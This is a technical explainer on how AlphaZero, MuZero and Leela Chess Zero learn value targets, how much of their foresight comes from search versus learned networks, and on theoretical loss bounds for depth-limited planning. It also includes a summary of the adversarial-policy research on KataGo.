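AlphaZero's critic predicts how games end when AlphaZero plays both sides. Early in training, those games are nearly random, so the values describe nearly random play. The values improve as the program does, but they still predict the results of its own play rather than perfect play. If the program hasn't learned to win a certain endgame, many of its training games from there will end in draws, and the critic will learn a value closer to 0 than to 1. The program also makes some random moves to explore, and their effects on the results enter the training target.

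The target also does not favour quick wins over slow ones, because checkmate in three moves and checkmate in a hundred both give z = 1. A longer win gives the program more chances to go wrong, which may lower the estimated value slightly, but that difference disappears once the program wins reliably from both positions. Like a program using a tablebase that stores only results, it can then move its pieces back and forth without lowering its score.

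Leela Chess Zero's developers call this "shuffling". In May 2020, the project announced on its site that it supported a "moves left head", an extra network output that predicts how much longer the game will last (Lc0, 2020). The search can use this prediction to choose the shorter of two routes to a win. In the forum thread *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?*, Pfannschmidt wrote that with suitable settings the program would favour the quickest win and shuffle much less.

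Braun uses discounting for the same purpose. His search multiplies values by 0.99 for each ply it carries them back, so a win 10 plies deep counts as 0.90 and one 50 plies deep as 0.61. He also discounts the training target by 0.998 per remaining ply, so a win 100 plies away counts as 0.82. This second discount has a scale of 1/(1 − 0.998) = 500 plies, twice the maximum length of a game, so it shortens the critic's horizon only modestly. Discounting also makes a delayed loss look less bad. Braun's program got better at finishing won games, but he had changed several things at once and couldn't establish whether either discount helped.

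The value also doesn't account for anything after the game. If a player needs only a draw in the last round to win a match, a draw is as good as a win, but AlphaZero's critic still scores the draw as 0 and the win as 1. Its forecasts don't carry over to other games either. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

### MuZero's targets in Atari games

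AlphaZero needs the rules of the game to simulate moves, but its successor MuZero learns a model instead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes three connected networks. The first converts the board or screen into a hidden state, a list of numbers with no prescribed meaning. The second takes a hidden state and an action and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward. The third takes any hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, which the search uses at its leaves.

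In chess, shogi and Go, MuZero, like AlphaZero, trains its values on the final result with γ = 1. But its search can't detect the end of a game and may continue past it. Training therefore treats the final state as repeating forever, so the network learns to give the same value at every later step.

Atari video games require a different target. Points arrive throughout the game, and an episode can last 30 minutes. MuZero sends its experience to the training process in pieces of 200 moves, so the final score is usually not available yet. Schrittwieser and colleagues use an n-step target instead:

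z = r₁ + γ·r₂ + … + γ^(n−1)·r_n + γ^n · ν

The r's are the real rewards from the next n decisions. The last term uses ν, the value that MuZero's search computed for the state it actually reached n decisions later. In the Atari experiments, n is 10 and γ is 0.997.

Suppose the program receives a reward of 5 on the third decision, nothing on the other nine, and the search value after the tenth is 40. The target is 0.997² × 5 + 0.997^10 × 40 = 4.97 + 38.82 = 43.79. Almost nine-tenths of it comes from the search value, which is itself an estimate. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) explains that MuZero computes values in its search tree by averaging returns that end in the value network's estimates. Each return is the sum of the predicted rewards along a simulation's path and the discounted value of its leaf, as in the score formula for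 a plan.

Atari scores also have no fixed range, so a Q of several thousand would far outweigh the exploration term in the selection rule. MuZero therefore rescales each Q by the lowest and highest values found in the tree so far. If these are 40 and 60, a Q of 50 becomes 0.5.

### Why ten steps of reward don't limit the horizon

The critic's horizon extends beyond ten decisions even though its target includes only ten real rewards, because the value at the tenth step was itself trained on what came after it. One-step targets were enough in the maze experiment for the same reason.

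Suppose the only reward in a sequence of states is 1, received on the hundredth decision. Suppose also that all values start at zero, the learner stores every state's value exactly, and the search adds nothing. In the first round of training, the state after decision 90 learns a value of 0.997^9 = 0.973, because the reward falls within its ten-step target. In the second round, the target for the state after decision 80 contains no real reward, but it includes the value learned for the state after decision 90, so the earlier state learns 0.997^10 × 0.973 = 0.944. Each round extends the learned values ten decisions further back. In the tenth round, the starting state learns 0.997^99 = 0.743, which is exactly the discounted value of the reward.

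In general, once learning has settled, the value of a state equals the sum of the next n discounted rewards plus γ^n times the value of the state n steps later. That later value can be expanded in the same way, and repeating the substitution gives the discounted sum of all future rewards, whatever n is. The choice of n therefore doesn't change which rewards the trained critic's values include, but it does affect how much the target depends on estimates and how quickly a reward affects the values of earlier states. With n = 1, the starting state in the example would have needed 100 rounds instead of 10. A short target does limit the horizon if its last term is fixed at zero or comes from a critic that itself covers only a limited number of steps.

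Schrittwieser and colleagues reduced n to 5 in a version called MuZero Reanalyze, which searches old positions again with the latest network and learns from less experience. This version also ends its target with a direct network estimate instead of a search value. By the same argument, its critic can still learn about rewards far more than five decisions away.

In real training, the network only approximates values, so errors can travel back to earlier states along with rewards. The agent must also encounter a reward before any target can include it. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the first points require a long series of correct actions, MuZero scored 0, against 4,753 for human testers. It probably encountered rewards too rarely in training for its value network to learn from them.

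The discount factor sets the time scale. With γ = 0.997, 1/(1 − γ) is about 333 decisions. MuZero makes one decision every four frames, and Atari games run at 60 frames per second, so 333 decisions take about 22 seconds of play. A reward that far away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

| Quantity in MuZero's Atari setup | Decisions | Time in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Model steps in one training example (K) | 5 | 0.33 seconds |
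| Real rewards in the value target (n) | 10 | 0.67 seconds |
| Discount scale, 1/(1 − γ) | 333 | 22 seconds |
| Delay at which a reward keeps 1% of its weight | 1,533 | 102 seconds |
| Longest episode | 27,000 | 30 minutes |

At the start of a long episode, MuZero's Atari critic therefore gives almost no weight to points near the end, such as those that arrive 30 minutes later, unlike its board-game critic.

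K is the number of consecutive model steps that training checks directly. In training, MuZero starts from a recorded state and runs its model through the next five actions it actually took. It compares the reward, move probabilities and value predicted after each action with the recorded targets. The target for the value after the fifth action combines the next ten real rewards with a search value from the state that follows them. K does not limit foresight, because the value at the end of the chain can refer to rewards hundreds of decisions later, and the search may use the model for more than five steps.

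### Later changes to the value target

Several successors of AlphaZero have replaced some or all of the final result with an estimate. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* page mentions experiments that trained the critic on the average value from the search instead of the result. Braun mixes in the search value at a weight of up to 10%. At the full 10%, a won position with a search value of 0.3 gets a training target of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93, before discounting. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) replaces the final result with a discounted n-step target. This target resembles MuZero's, but it ends with the value network's estimate instead of a search value, and it omits that estimate if the episode has already finished.

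Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, tested the shortest possible target. For each legal move, their program computes the immediate reward minus the discounted value of the next position to the opponent, and it uses the highest result as the target. It uses no tree search in training, and at least in its basic form it looks only one move ahead when it plays.

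They compared it with their own version of AlphaZero on Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, a board-connection game. Perfect solvers exist for both games, so they could measure each critic's error against the true values. Both programs trained on the same number of positions with the same number of updates. The one-step targets produced more accurate values in both games, even when AlphaZero used 512 simulations per move. Connect Four can last 42 moves, so the critic had learned to predict results dozens of moves ahead, even though each training target covered only one move.

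Part of the difference probably comes from exploration, because AlphaZero's target includes the effects of every later mistake in the game, while the one-step target uses the next move that the current critic rates best. Targets built from a network's own estimates can make training unstable, but none of the 20 runs in either game diverged. Boige and colleagues suggest that the alternation between players helps keep training stable, because an overestimate for one player becomes an underestimate for the opponent one ply earlier, but they haven't tested this.

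Better values didn't always lead to better play. Against AlphaZero with 512 simulations, the one-step program scored −0.09 in Connect Four and +0.38 in Hex, on a scale from −1 (losing every game) to +1 (winning every game). It needed at most 7 network evaluations per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex. In Othello and 9×9 Go, it lost to MiniZero, an AlphaZero-style program that used 200 simulations per move. But when Boige and colleagues used their critic's values at the leaves of MiniZero's search and kept everything else the same, MiniZero played better in both games. They haven't tried the method on chess or full-sized Go.

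## How much of AlphaZero's and MuZero's foresight comes from search

AlphaZero's and MuZero's foresight could come from the search itself, from the critic that scores the leaves, or from the policy network, which proposes moves before any search and has learned to imitate earlier searches. Several groups have tried to separate these sources by shortening or removing the search while keeping the trained networks. This reduced performance only a little in most video games and control tasks but a lot in Go, although the programs still played Go well.

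### Playing the policy network's first choice

An AlphaZero-style program can play without search by picking the move its policy network gives the highest probability. It then evaluates the current position once, without simulating any moves.

In DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, the program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 using the network alone. The lower rating was close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. A 400-point Elo lead corresponds to an expected score of about 91%, so a gap of more than 2,000 points means that the network alone would almost never beat the full program.

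But much of the network's strength also comes from search. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 20%, and search finds that the move wins material five plies later and spends 70% of its simulations there. Training then raises the network's probability towards 70%, so in similar positions it may propose the move without any simulations. Later searches start from these better proposals and can find more distant consequences, which the network then learns too. Removing search from a finished program therefore shows only what search still adds after training.

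Search adds little to MuZero's play in Atari games. Schrittwieser and colleagues ran trained MuZero networks with different numbers of simulations per move. MuZero already played well with one simulation, which amounts to following the policy network. Its average score across 57 games rose slightly up to about 100 simulations and then levelled off. In Go, the networks had trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, but they kept getting stronger as search time increased to 10 seconds. These longer searches worked as well with MuZero's learned model as with the exact rules AlphaZero uses. The gains may have stopped earlier in Atari because the learned model is less accurate there, although the policy may also have had less room to improve.

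Training needs little search in some games. In Ms. Pacman, MuZero learned an effective policy with only six simulations per move, fewer than the eight available actions, though more simulations led to much higher scores. Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a version that learned action values directly and used no search at any stage. It learned more slowly than MuZero and finished with a much lower score.

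*Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss et al., 2024) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on positions from 10 million human games. Every training label came from a brief search by Stockfish, which estimated the chance of winning after each legal move. The network predicts these estimates and plays the move with the highest prediction. Without searching during play, it reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess.

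### Taking search out of MuZero one use at a time

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues ran the most systematic tests in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They used eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a small maze game called Minipacman, Go on a 9×9 board, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and three simulated control problems. In one of these, Acrobot, the program must swing a double pendulum upright and balance it.

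MuZero uses search to compute the targets for its policy network, to choose actions during training, and to choose actions after training. Hamrick and colleagues trained versions that used search for only some of these purposes. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

| Where the program uses full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one-step look-ahead for the policy targets) | 46.7% |
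| Policy targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions in training | 66.7% |
| Policy targets and choosing actions in training | 90.3% |
| All of these, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit therefore came during training. Search gave the policy better moves to imitate and led the program into more useful situations to learn from. Which of these was needed depended on the task. In Sokoban, the version that used full search only to choose training actions scored no better than an untrained network. In Acrobot, the same was true of the version that used search only for policy targets.

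Although the median was 90.3%, search after training mattered a great deal in two tasks. The table below gives the scores of policies that trained with full search but played without it. The last column, from a separate experiment on search depth, gives the rank correlation between the depth limit in training and the resulting score. A correlation of 1 means that a deeper limit always went with a higher score, and −1 means that it always went with a lower one.

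| Task | Score without search after training | Correlation of depth with score |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 32.6% | 0.55 |
| 9×9 Go | 55.5% | 0.96 |
| Humanoid | 87.7% | none detected |
| Sokoban | 88.1% | 0.59 |
| Ms. Pacman | 92.5% | 0.52 |
| Cheetah | 94.8% | none detected |
| Minipacman | 96.8% | −0.88 |
| Hero | 100.3% | none detected |

In Go, full MuZero won 72% of its games against Pachi, a program that plays at a strong amateur level, compared with 40% for the policy alone. In Sokoban, full MuZero solved 97% of the puzzles, compared with 85% for the policy alone.

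Another test varied the number of simulations after training in every task except Go. Search at the usual setting, between 10 and 50 simulations depending on the task, improved scores by 7.4 percentage points over no search. More search didn't help further, and at 625 simulations the median score was 4.7 points lower than at the usual setting. Errors in the learned model probably build up over long simulations. But even when Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the real game simulator, extra simulations raised the median score by only about two points. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled, but the simulator also revealed information hidden from the player, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

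### Training with a two-step search

In the depth experiment, Hamrick and colleagues limited search depth during training to 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps, or left it unlimited, while keeping the number of simulations the same. At the limit, the search stopped and used the critic's value estimate.

Search depth made little difference in most tasks. A two-step limit still produced reasonable policies in Sokoban and even in Go. Deeper search consistently helped in Go, with a rank correlation of 0.96, but that figure doesn't measure the size of the benefit. In Minipacman, deeper search made the policy worse, possibly because the game's ghosts move at random while MuZero's learned model is deterministic, so a long simulation can drift far from what will happen.

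Hamrick and colleagues scored the trained policies playing without search, so their results show how deep the search must be for training a good policy, but not how well a finished MuZero plays if its search must stop after two steps.

Limiting the search depth also didn't shorten the critic's horizon. In Sokoban, the critic trained on the same kind of ten-step target as in Atari, with γ = 0.99, so a two-step search used leaf values that could reflect events dozens of steps later. The Go critic trained on targets like KnightCap's, with λ = 0.99, so with 60 moves left, about 55% of the weight fell on the final result. With leaf values of zero, a two-step search would have ignored everything beyond those two steps. Hamrick and colleagues didn't test that case, so their results support shallow search only when it is combined with a long-horizon critic.

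### The critic without the policy

A one-step search is enough if the leaf values are exact. Hamrick and colleagues came close to testing this with MuZero's learned values, and the results were very bad.

Researchers replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. The new search did not use the policy network. It backed up the highest value instead of the average, then picked the action with the highest value. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five simulations amount to scoring each action once with the critic and taking the best. The program did far worse than when it followed the policy network without searching. The same happened when the search used the real simulator, so errors in the learned model weren't the cause.

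Their explanation is that the critic's values are unreliable after actions that the policy rarely takes. Suppose a good push in Sokoban leads to a state with a value of 0.80, and the policy gives that push a probability of 95%. Another push, with a probability of 1%, jams a box against a wall. It is worth 0, but the critic was trained on few such states and gives it a value of 0.85. Breadth-first search tries both pushes and picks the bad one. Under AlphaZero's selection rule with c = 1.5, the bad push would have an exploration term of only 1.5 × 0.01 × √25 = 0.075 after 25 simulations, so the search would keep returning to the good push and probably never evaluate the bad one.

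The policy therefore protects the search from bad leaf values. This makes it hard to say how much foresight comes from the critic, which is accurate mainly along the lines the policy already favours. The one-step program of Boige and colleagues played well from its critic alone. That may be because it also used the critic to choose its training moves, so when the critic overrated a move, the program would soon play it and learn from the result.

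### Look-ahead inside a single network evaluation

A program that doesn't search may still compute future moves inside its network. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for such computation in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024). The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can check whether the activations on a particular square affect the choice of move.

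The researchers needed positions that were unlikely to be solvable by rules of thumb. From 900,000 puzzles with a single winning move, they removed those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that the main network got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. To play the knight move for the right reason, the network would have to consider that the rook can later move to h4. This work counts each ply as a move, so the rook move is the third.

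Jenner and colleagues' main method was activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered board, for instance with one piece removed, that greatly changed Leela's output but hardly affected the weaker network's. They ran Leela on both boards, copied the activations for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run, and measured how much less probable the correct first move became. Patching the third move's destination square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, averaged 0.55.

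They also found an attention head, a component that moves information between squares, that often carried information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. A single number governs this link, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. When they set it to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. They then trained a simple classifier to read the third move's destination from the network's activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when the network had random weights.

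These results are good evidence that the network looks three plies ahead in difficult tactical positions. They don't show that it looks ahead in ordinary positions, or that it compares several lines as a search does.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to longer puzzles and found effects from the fifth and seventh plies. The effects weakened with distance, and those from the seventh ply were close to the limit of detection. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which Leela gave about equal probability to two good first moves. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more probable, which suggests that the network compares the two lines. Cruz cautions that these methods can't settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

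Look-ahead inside Leela's network doesn't always determine its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, passed each layer's activations through Leela's policy output to see which move the network would have chosen at that point. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move but the final output did not. These positions still showed signs of look-ahead. The right move usually involved a sacrifice, and the later layers shifted towards safer play. Adjusting the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats led the network to solve 71.7% of the puzzles.

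Search can correct the same failures. In 97% of these puzzles, Leela's value output gave a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the policy chose, so a one-ply search comparing just those two moves would have picked the right one. With the search settings that Leela uses to generate training games, the right move received the most simulations in 99.4% of cases. Search can therefore help by using the value output to override the policy's choice, even when it looks no further ahead than the network does.

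This is the reverse of the Sokoban result, where letting the critic override the policy ruined the program's play. The two findings are compatible, because Sandmann and colleagues selected positions in which the policy was wrong and compared only two moves in each. A search that uses both networks can benefit from the critic's corrections without relying on its value for every legal move.

Search depth understates how many plies a planner computes explicitly when it uses such a network at its leaves. If the evaluation itself looks several plies ahead, a three-ply search may take account of specific moves well beyond the third ply. The size of this effect is unknown because the experiments measured the policy output and not the leaf value, which comes from the same transformer.

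### When training didn't cover the position

None of these experiments measured the effective horizon directly. To do that, a researcher would have to place a reward at increasing distances and record when it stopped changing the first action. A high score without search shows that a program acts well, which in Sokoban or Go must require accounting for some long-range consequences, but the score doesn't measure how distant those consequences are.

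How much foresight comes from search would also depend on whether the reward was present during training. Suppose that after training, someone adds a bonus to the simulator, 20 steps from the start of the game. The policy and critic don't account for it because they were trained without it. Search can respond to the bonus only if it reaches it, so the effective horizon for this reward is the search depth, even if the critic accounts for other rewards much further ahead.

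Hamrick and colleagues tested search in unfamiliar situations by training Minipacman programs on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and running them on new ones. With the learned model, search gave very slight gains up to 125 simulations, after which scores dropped sharply. With the real simulator, search helped more, especially for programs that had seen few mazes. The simulator modelled the new mazes exactly, but the leaf values had been learned on other mazes, and scores levelled off far below those of a program trained on the new ones. At 3,125 simulations, scores began to fall even with the simulator.

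A more extreme case comes from KataGo, an open-source Go program in the style of AlphaZero that is much stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent specifically to beat it. This opponent loses to human amateurs, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo's network evaluates the ring as safe, and by the time KataGo reacts, it can no longer save the stones. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method and beat KataGo without help from a computer.

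More search made KataGo harder to beat, but it still lost most games at ten million simulations per move, thousands of times more than it normally needs for superhuman play. AlphaZero's averaging works best when errors differ between leaves and partly cancel. Here, nearly every leaf contains the same ring of stones, and the network makes the same mistake about it. The loss can affect KataGo's choice only when the search reaches the capture or gets close enough for the network to recognise the danger. KataGo's critic was trained on the results of whole games, but for this loss its effective horizon extended little beyond the search.

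In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. The first was to train KataGo on hand-built positions containing such rings, which its developers had already begun to do. The second was to train it repeatedly against new attackers. The third was to replace its convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods layer by layer, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, and most of the reliable new attacks again used rings.

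## What wrong or missing leaf values can cost in theory

KataGo's losses show that one shared error in the leaf values can defeat a very deep search, but they don't show how much an error of a given size can cost. There is a standard bound for Markov decision processes. Let ε be the largest difference between any leaf value and the optimal value V*. If a planner has an exact model, searches every plan to depth D and plans again after each action, then

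loss ≤ 2·γ^D·ε / (1 − γ)

where the loss is V* at the starting state minus the return the planner can expect to earn.

### Where the bound comes from

If each leaf value is wrong by at most ε, an action's score one step above the leaves is wrong by at most γε, because the score is the action's reward plus γ times a leaf value. The backup keeps the highest of these scores, which can't be further off than the score with the largest error. Each further backup multiplies the largest possible error by γ, so after D backups the score of each first action is wrong by at most γ^D·ε. *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Winnicki, Lubars and colleagues, 2021) describes this multiplication by γ at each backup as a well-known property of the Bellman operator, the function that performs one backup for every state.

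At worst, the best action scores too low by γ^D·ε and a worse action scores too high by the same amount. Choosing the worse action therefore loses at most 2γ^D·ε in value, assuming optimal play afterwards. But the planner may make the same kind of mistake at every later step. Adding up the discounted losses multiplies the bound by 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

A planner can lose almost as much as the bound allows. Suppose γ = 0.9, D = 5, and at every step the agent chooses between a good action with a reward of 0.8 and a poor one with a reward of 0.21. Neither affects later choices, so every state is worth 8. The critic scores a state 8.5 if the agent took the poor action exactly five steps earlier and 7.5 if it took the good one, so ε = 0.5. The best plan that starts with the good action scores 7.7048. The best plan that starts with the poor action continues with four good ones and scores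 7.7052. The planner therefore takes the poor action, and it makes the same choice every time it replans. It earns 2.1 instead of 8, a loss of 5.9, which matches the bound to one decimal place.

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, prove a similar bound for their method, LOOP. With an exact model and a perfect search, it becomes

loss ≤ 2·γ^D·ε / (1 − γ^D)

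The denominator differs because their proof assumes that the agent carries out all D steps of a plan before it plans again, so a leaf error can mislead it only once every D steps. In the example, such an agent would take the poor action once and then the four good ones, for a total loss of 1.44. LOOP replans after every step, but Sikchi and colleagues assumed otherwise to simplify the proof. Replanning after every step still has a large practical advantage, because the agent can correct its course when the model is wrong.

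### Why zero is no worse than any other constant

If every plan has exactly D steps and no episode can end sooner, adding a constant c to every leaf value adds γ^D·c to every plan's score, so the ranking of plans doesn't change. A planner with 0 at every leaf therefore picks the same actions as one with 5 at every leaf.

Setting every leaf value to the midpoint of V*'s range instead of 0 halves the error that the bound has to allow for. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, V* lies between 0 and 10, so a leaf value of 0 can be wrong by up to 10 and a leaf value of 5 by up to 5. The planner chooses the same actions with either value, so the guarantee for ε = 5 covers both. Sikchi and colleagues treat zero leaf values as a special case in which ε is the largest value of V*, which can make the bound twice as pessimistic as necessary.

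With learned critics too, only differences in error between leaves can change the planner's choice. If a critic overrates every state by between 3 and 4, subtracting 3.5 from all its values leaves errors of at most 0.5 in either direction and doesn't change the planner's choices. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the critic of TD-MPC2, a planner for simulated robots, overestimated returns by 15% in a task with a one-legged robot and by 2,159% in a humanoid running task. An average overestimate therefore doesn't determine the planner's loss, although errors as large as the second are unlikely to be the same in every state.

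The constant does matter if some plans end early. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 and a search depth of 3 can stop now for a reward of 1 or continue for 0.2 per step indefinitely, which is worth 2. With zero leaf values, continuing scores 0.54, so the planner stops. With leaf values of 5, continuing scores 4.19, so the planner correctly continues. But it would also continue, wrongly, if each step gave a reward of only 0.05, which makes continuing worth 0.5. The same problem arises if the search is deeper in some lines than in others, because discounting then gives the constant a different weight at different depths.

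### Trading leaf accuracy for search depth

The bound depends on the product γ^D·ε, so a planner can tighten it by reducing the leaf error or by searching deeper. Reducing the error by a factor of k tightens the bound as much as searching ln k / ln(1/γ) steps deeper. At γ = 0.9, replacing a constant leaf value with a critic whose error is at most 0.5 reduces ε tenfold, which is equivalent to searching about 22 steps deeper. A critic that covers only a fixed number of further steps would still have its own cutoff error.

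| γ | Largest error of the best constant leaf value | Extra steps worth a halved error | Extra steps worth a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 7 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 14 | 45 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 69 | 230 |

Searching those extra steps usually takes a lot of computation. With two actions per state, 22 more steps multiply the number of plans by about 4 million, and with 30 actions, by about 3 × 10^32. Reducing a critic's largest error tenfold may also be difficult, but the planner doesn't have to repeat that work at every move.

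The computation needed to search deeper grows more slowly if many plans lead to the same states. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor, 2019) describes a search that first lists the states the agent can reach at each step, then backs up values through this list. The computation depends on the number of reachable states instead of the number of plans. On a large open grid with four moves, there are about 2 × 10^13 plans of 22 steps, but only about 4,300 combinations of step and square. In such a problem, searching 22 steps deeper may be easier than improving the critic.

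### When the model is wrong too

A learned model adds another source of error, which grows with search depth. Sikchi and colleagues measure it by ε_m, the most by which the model can misstate the probability of any event on the next step. After t steps, the error in a probability can reach t·ε_m. They add these errors up in a term C:

C = ε_m · [R·(γ + 2γ² + … + (D − 1)·γ^(D−1)) + D·γ^D·V_max]

R is the largest reward and V_max is the largest leaf value. The full bound is 2·(C + γ^D·ε + ε_p/2) / (1 − γ^D), where ε_p is the loss from failing to find the best plan in the model.

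If V_max has its natural size, R/(1 − γ), the model's contribution to the bound is the same at every depth, even though C increases with D. This is because C simplifies to ε_m·R·γ·(1 − γ^D)/(1 − γ)², and the factor 1 − γ^D cancels in the bound. The contribution does grow with depth if the leaf values have a smaller range or if the agent replans after every step, which suggests that deeper search can hurt in those cases. For an agent that replans after every step and searches perfectly, the argument used for the standard bound gives 2·(C + γ^D·ε)/(1 − γ). The table shows this bound for γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1, and ε_m = 0.001.

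| Largest leaf error | D = 1 | D = 5 | D = 10 | D = 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 6.6 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.05 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Deeper search improves the guarantee in the first row and weakens it in the second. It improves the guarantee only if the leaf error is above 0.09, the largest error that values from an endless search in this model could have.

This formula always favours either the shallowest or the deepest search, but experiments often find the best depth in between. *HaM-World* (2026) trained a planner for simulated control tasks and then changed only its search depth. The best depth was between 6 and 14 steps in all four tasks. At 20 steps, returns in three of the tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the planner's usual depth. Part of the decline may have come from the search itself, because the planner tried the same number of plans at every depth, and good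 long plans are harder to find.

### Shorter horizons as protection against overfitting

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) gives another reason to plan less far ahead. They used one discount factor to evaluate an agent but let it plan with a lower one, which shortens its planning horizon. If the model comes from little data, a planner with a long horizon can overfit, choosing a policy that looks good only because of chance patterns in the data.

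Their explanation is that a lower discount factor leaves fewer policies to choose from. Suppose the rewards are known and the model could be anything. At γ = 0, only one policy can be optimal, the one that takes the highest immediate reward in each state (if there are no ties). The set of policies that could be optimal never shrinks as γ rises. With S states and A actions, it eventually contains at least A^(S−2) policies, as long as the highest reward isn't available in every state. For 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 out of 1,024. With more policies to choose from, a bad one is more likely to look best in a faulty model.

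Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random problems of that size and judged the results with a discount factor of 0.99. The agent learned its model from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions. On average, the best discount factor for planning was no higher than about 0.65, which corresponds to a scale of 3 steps, compared with 100 steps for 0.99. The best discount factor rose as the agent had more data.

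They found the same pattern when they limited search depth in a task where a rover collects rock samples. The simulator was exact, but the planner's estimates were still noisy because it could run only a limited number of simulations. An intermediate depth always gave the highest reward, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

Lowering the discount factor makes the planner give less weight to distant rewards. A planner with a poor model and a good critic can instead search fewer steps and use the leaf values to estimate the rewards beyond them.

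### Why the guarantees are often empty

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 10, so no agent can lose more than 10. The standard bound on the loss from planning to depth D with a constant leaf value is 100·γ^D, which is 59 at depth 5 and falls below 10 only at depth 22. At γ = 0.99, the largest possible loss is 100, and the bound falls below it only at depth 459.

A planner with zero leaf values can still lose almost all the available reward. Suppose one route gives no reward for five steps and then 1 per step forever, which is worth 5.9 at γ = 0.9. The alternative gives 0.001 per step and keeps the first route available. A five-step planner with zero leaf values chooses the alternative every time and loses almost the whole 5.9, though this loss is only a tenth of what the bound allows.

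The bound is loose because it covers the worst case, in which the largest error occurs where it does the most harm at every step. Lin and colleagues call their own related bound "quite loose" because it also depends on the largest error anywhere. The first bound also doesn't account for how much better the best action is than the others. In the five-by-five grid with special squares A and B, moving left from one square scored 4.14 more than the next best move. A one-step search from that square would still choose left if every leaf value were wrong by up to 2.3.

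In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari look for properties of the problem that limit how much a planner with an accurate model loses by using a short horizon. Some of these properties depend only on the rewards, and others only on how actions change the state.

### Look-ahead as a Newton step

Bertsekas offers an explanation of why a planner can do well with poor leaf values. V* solves the Bellman equation, so a backup leaves it unchanged. Newton's method solves a difficult equation by replacing it with a straight-line approximation at the current guess and solving that. Bertsekas shows that one-step look-ahead does the same with the Bellman equation. The leaf values are the guess, the actions that look best under them define the straight line, and solving the approximation gives the true value of the policy that takes those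 actions.

For example, a problem might have a single state and two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode with a probability of 50%. Action B gives a reward of 0.5 and ends it with a probability of 10%. There is no other discounting. Always taking A is worth 2 and always taking B is worth 5, so V* = 5. With a leaf value of V, the planner values A at 1 + 0.5V and B at 0.5 + 0.9V, so it chooses B whenever V is above 1.25. A leaf value of 1.3 is wrong by 3.7, but the planner still acts optimally and loses nothing. With B's 90% chance of continuing the episode as the discount factor, the standard bound would allow a loss of 67.

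If the leaf value is 0, a one-step planner chooses A and earns 2. Searching deeper raises the value one step below the root to 1 at depth 2 and to 1.5 at depth 3, where the planner switches to B. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that each backup except the last is an ordinary one that reduces the error by a factor of γ, and only the choice at the root is a Newton step. Deep search therefore helps by bringing the guess close enough for the Newton step to work well.

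When the leaf values are close to correct, the planner's loss shrinks faster than the leaf error, which Bertsekas calls a superlinear relation. With a finite number of states and actions, the loss becomes zero once the errors are too small to change any choice. When the leaf values are far from correct, this relation is little help in predicting how well the planner will do.

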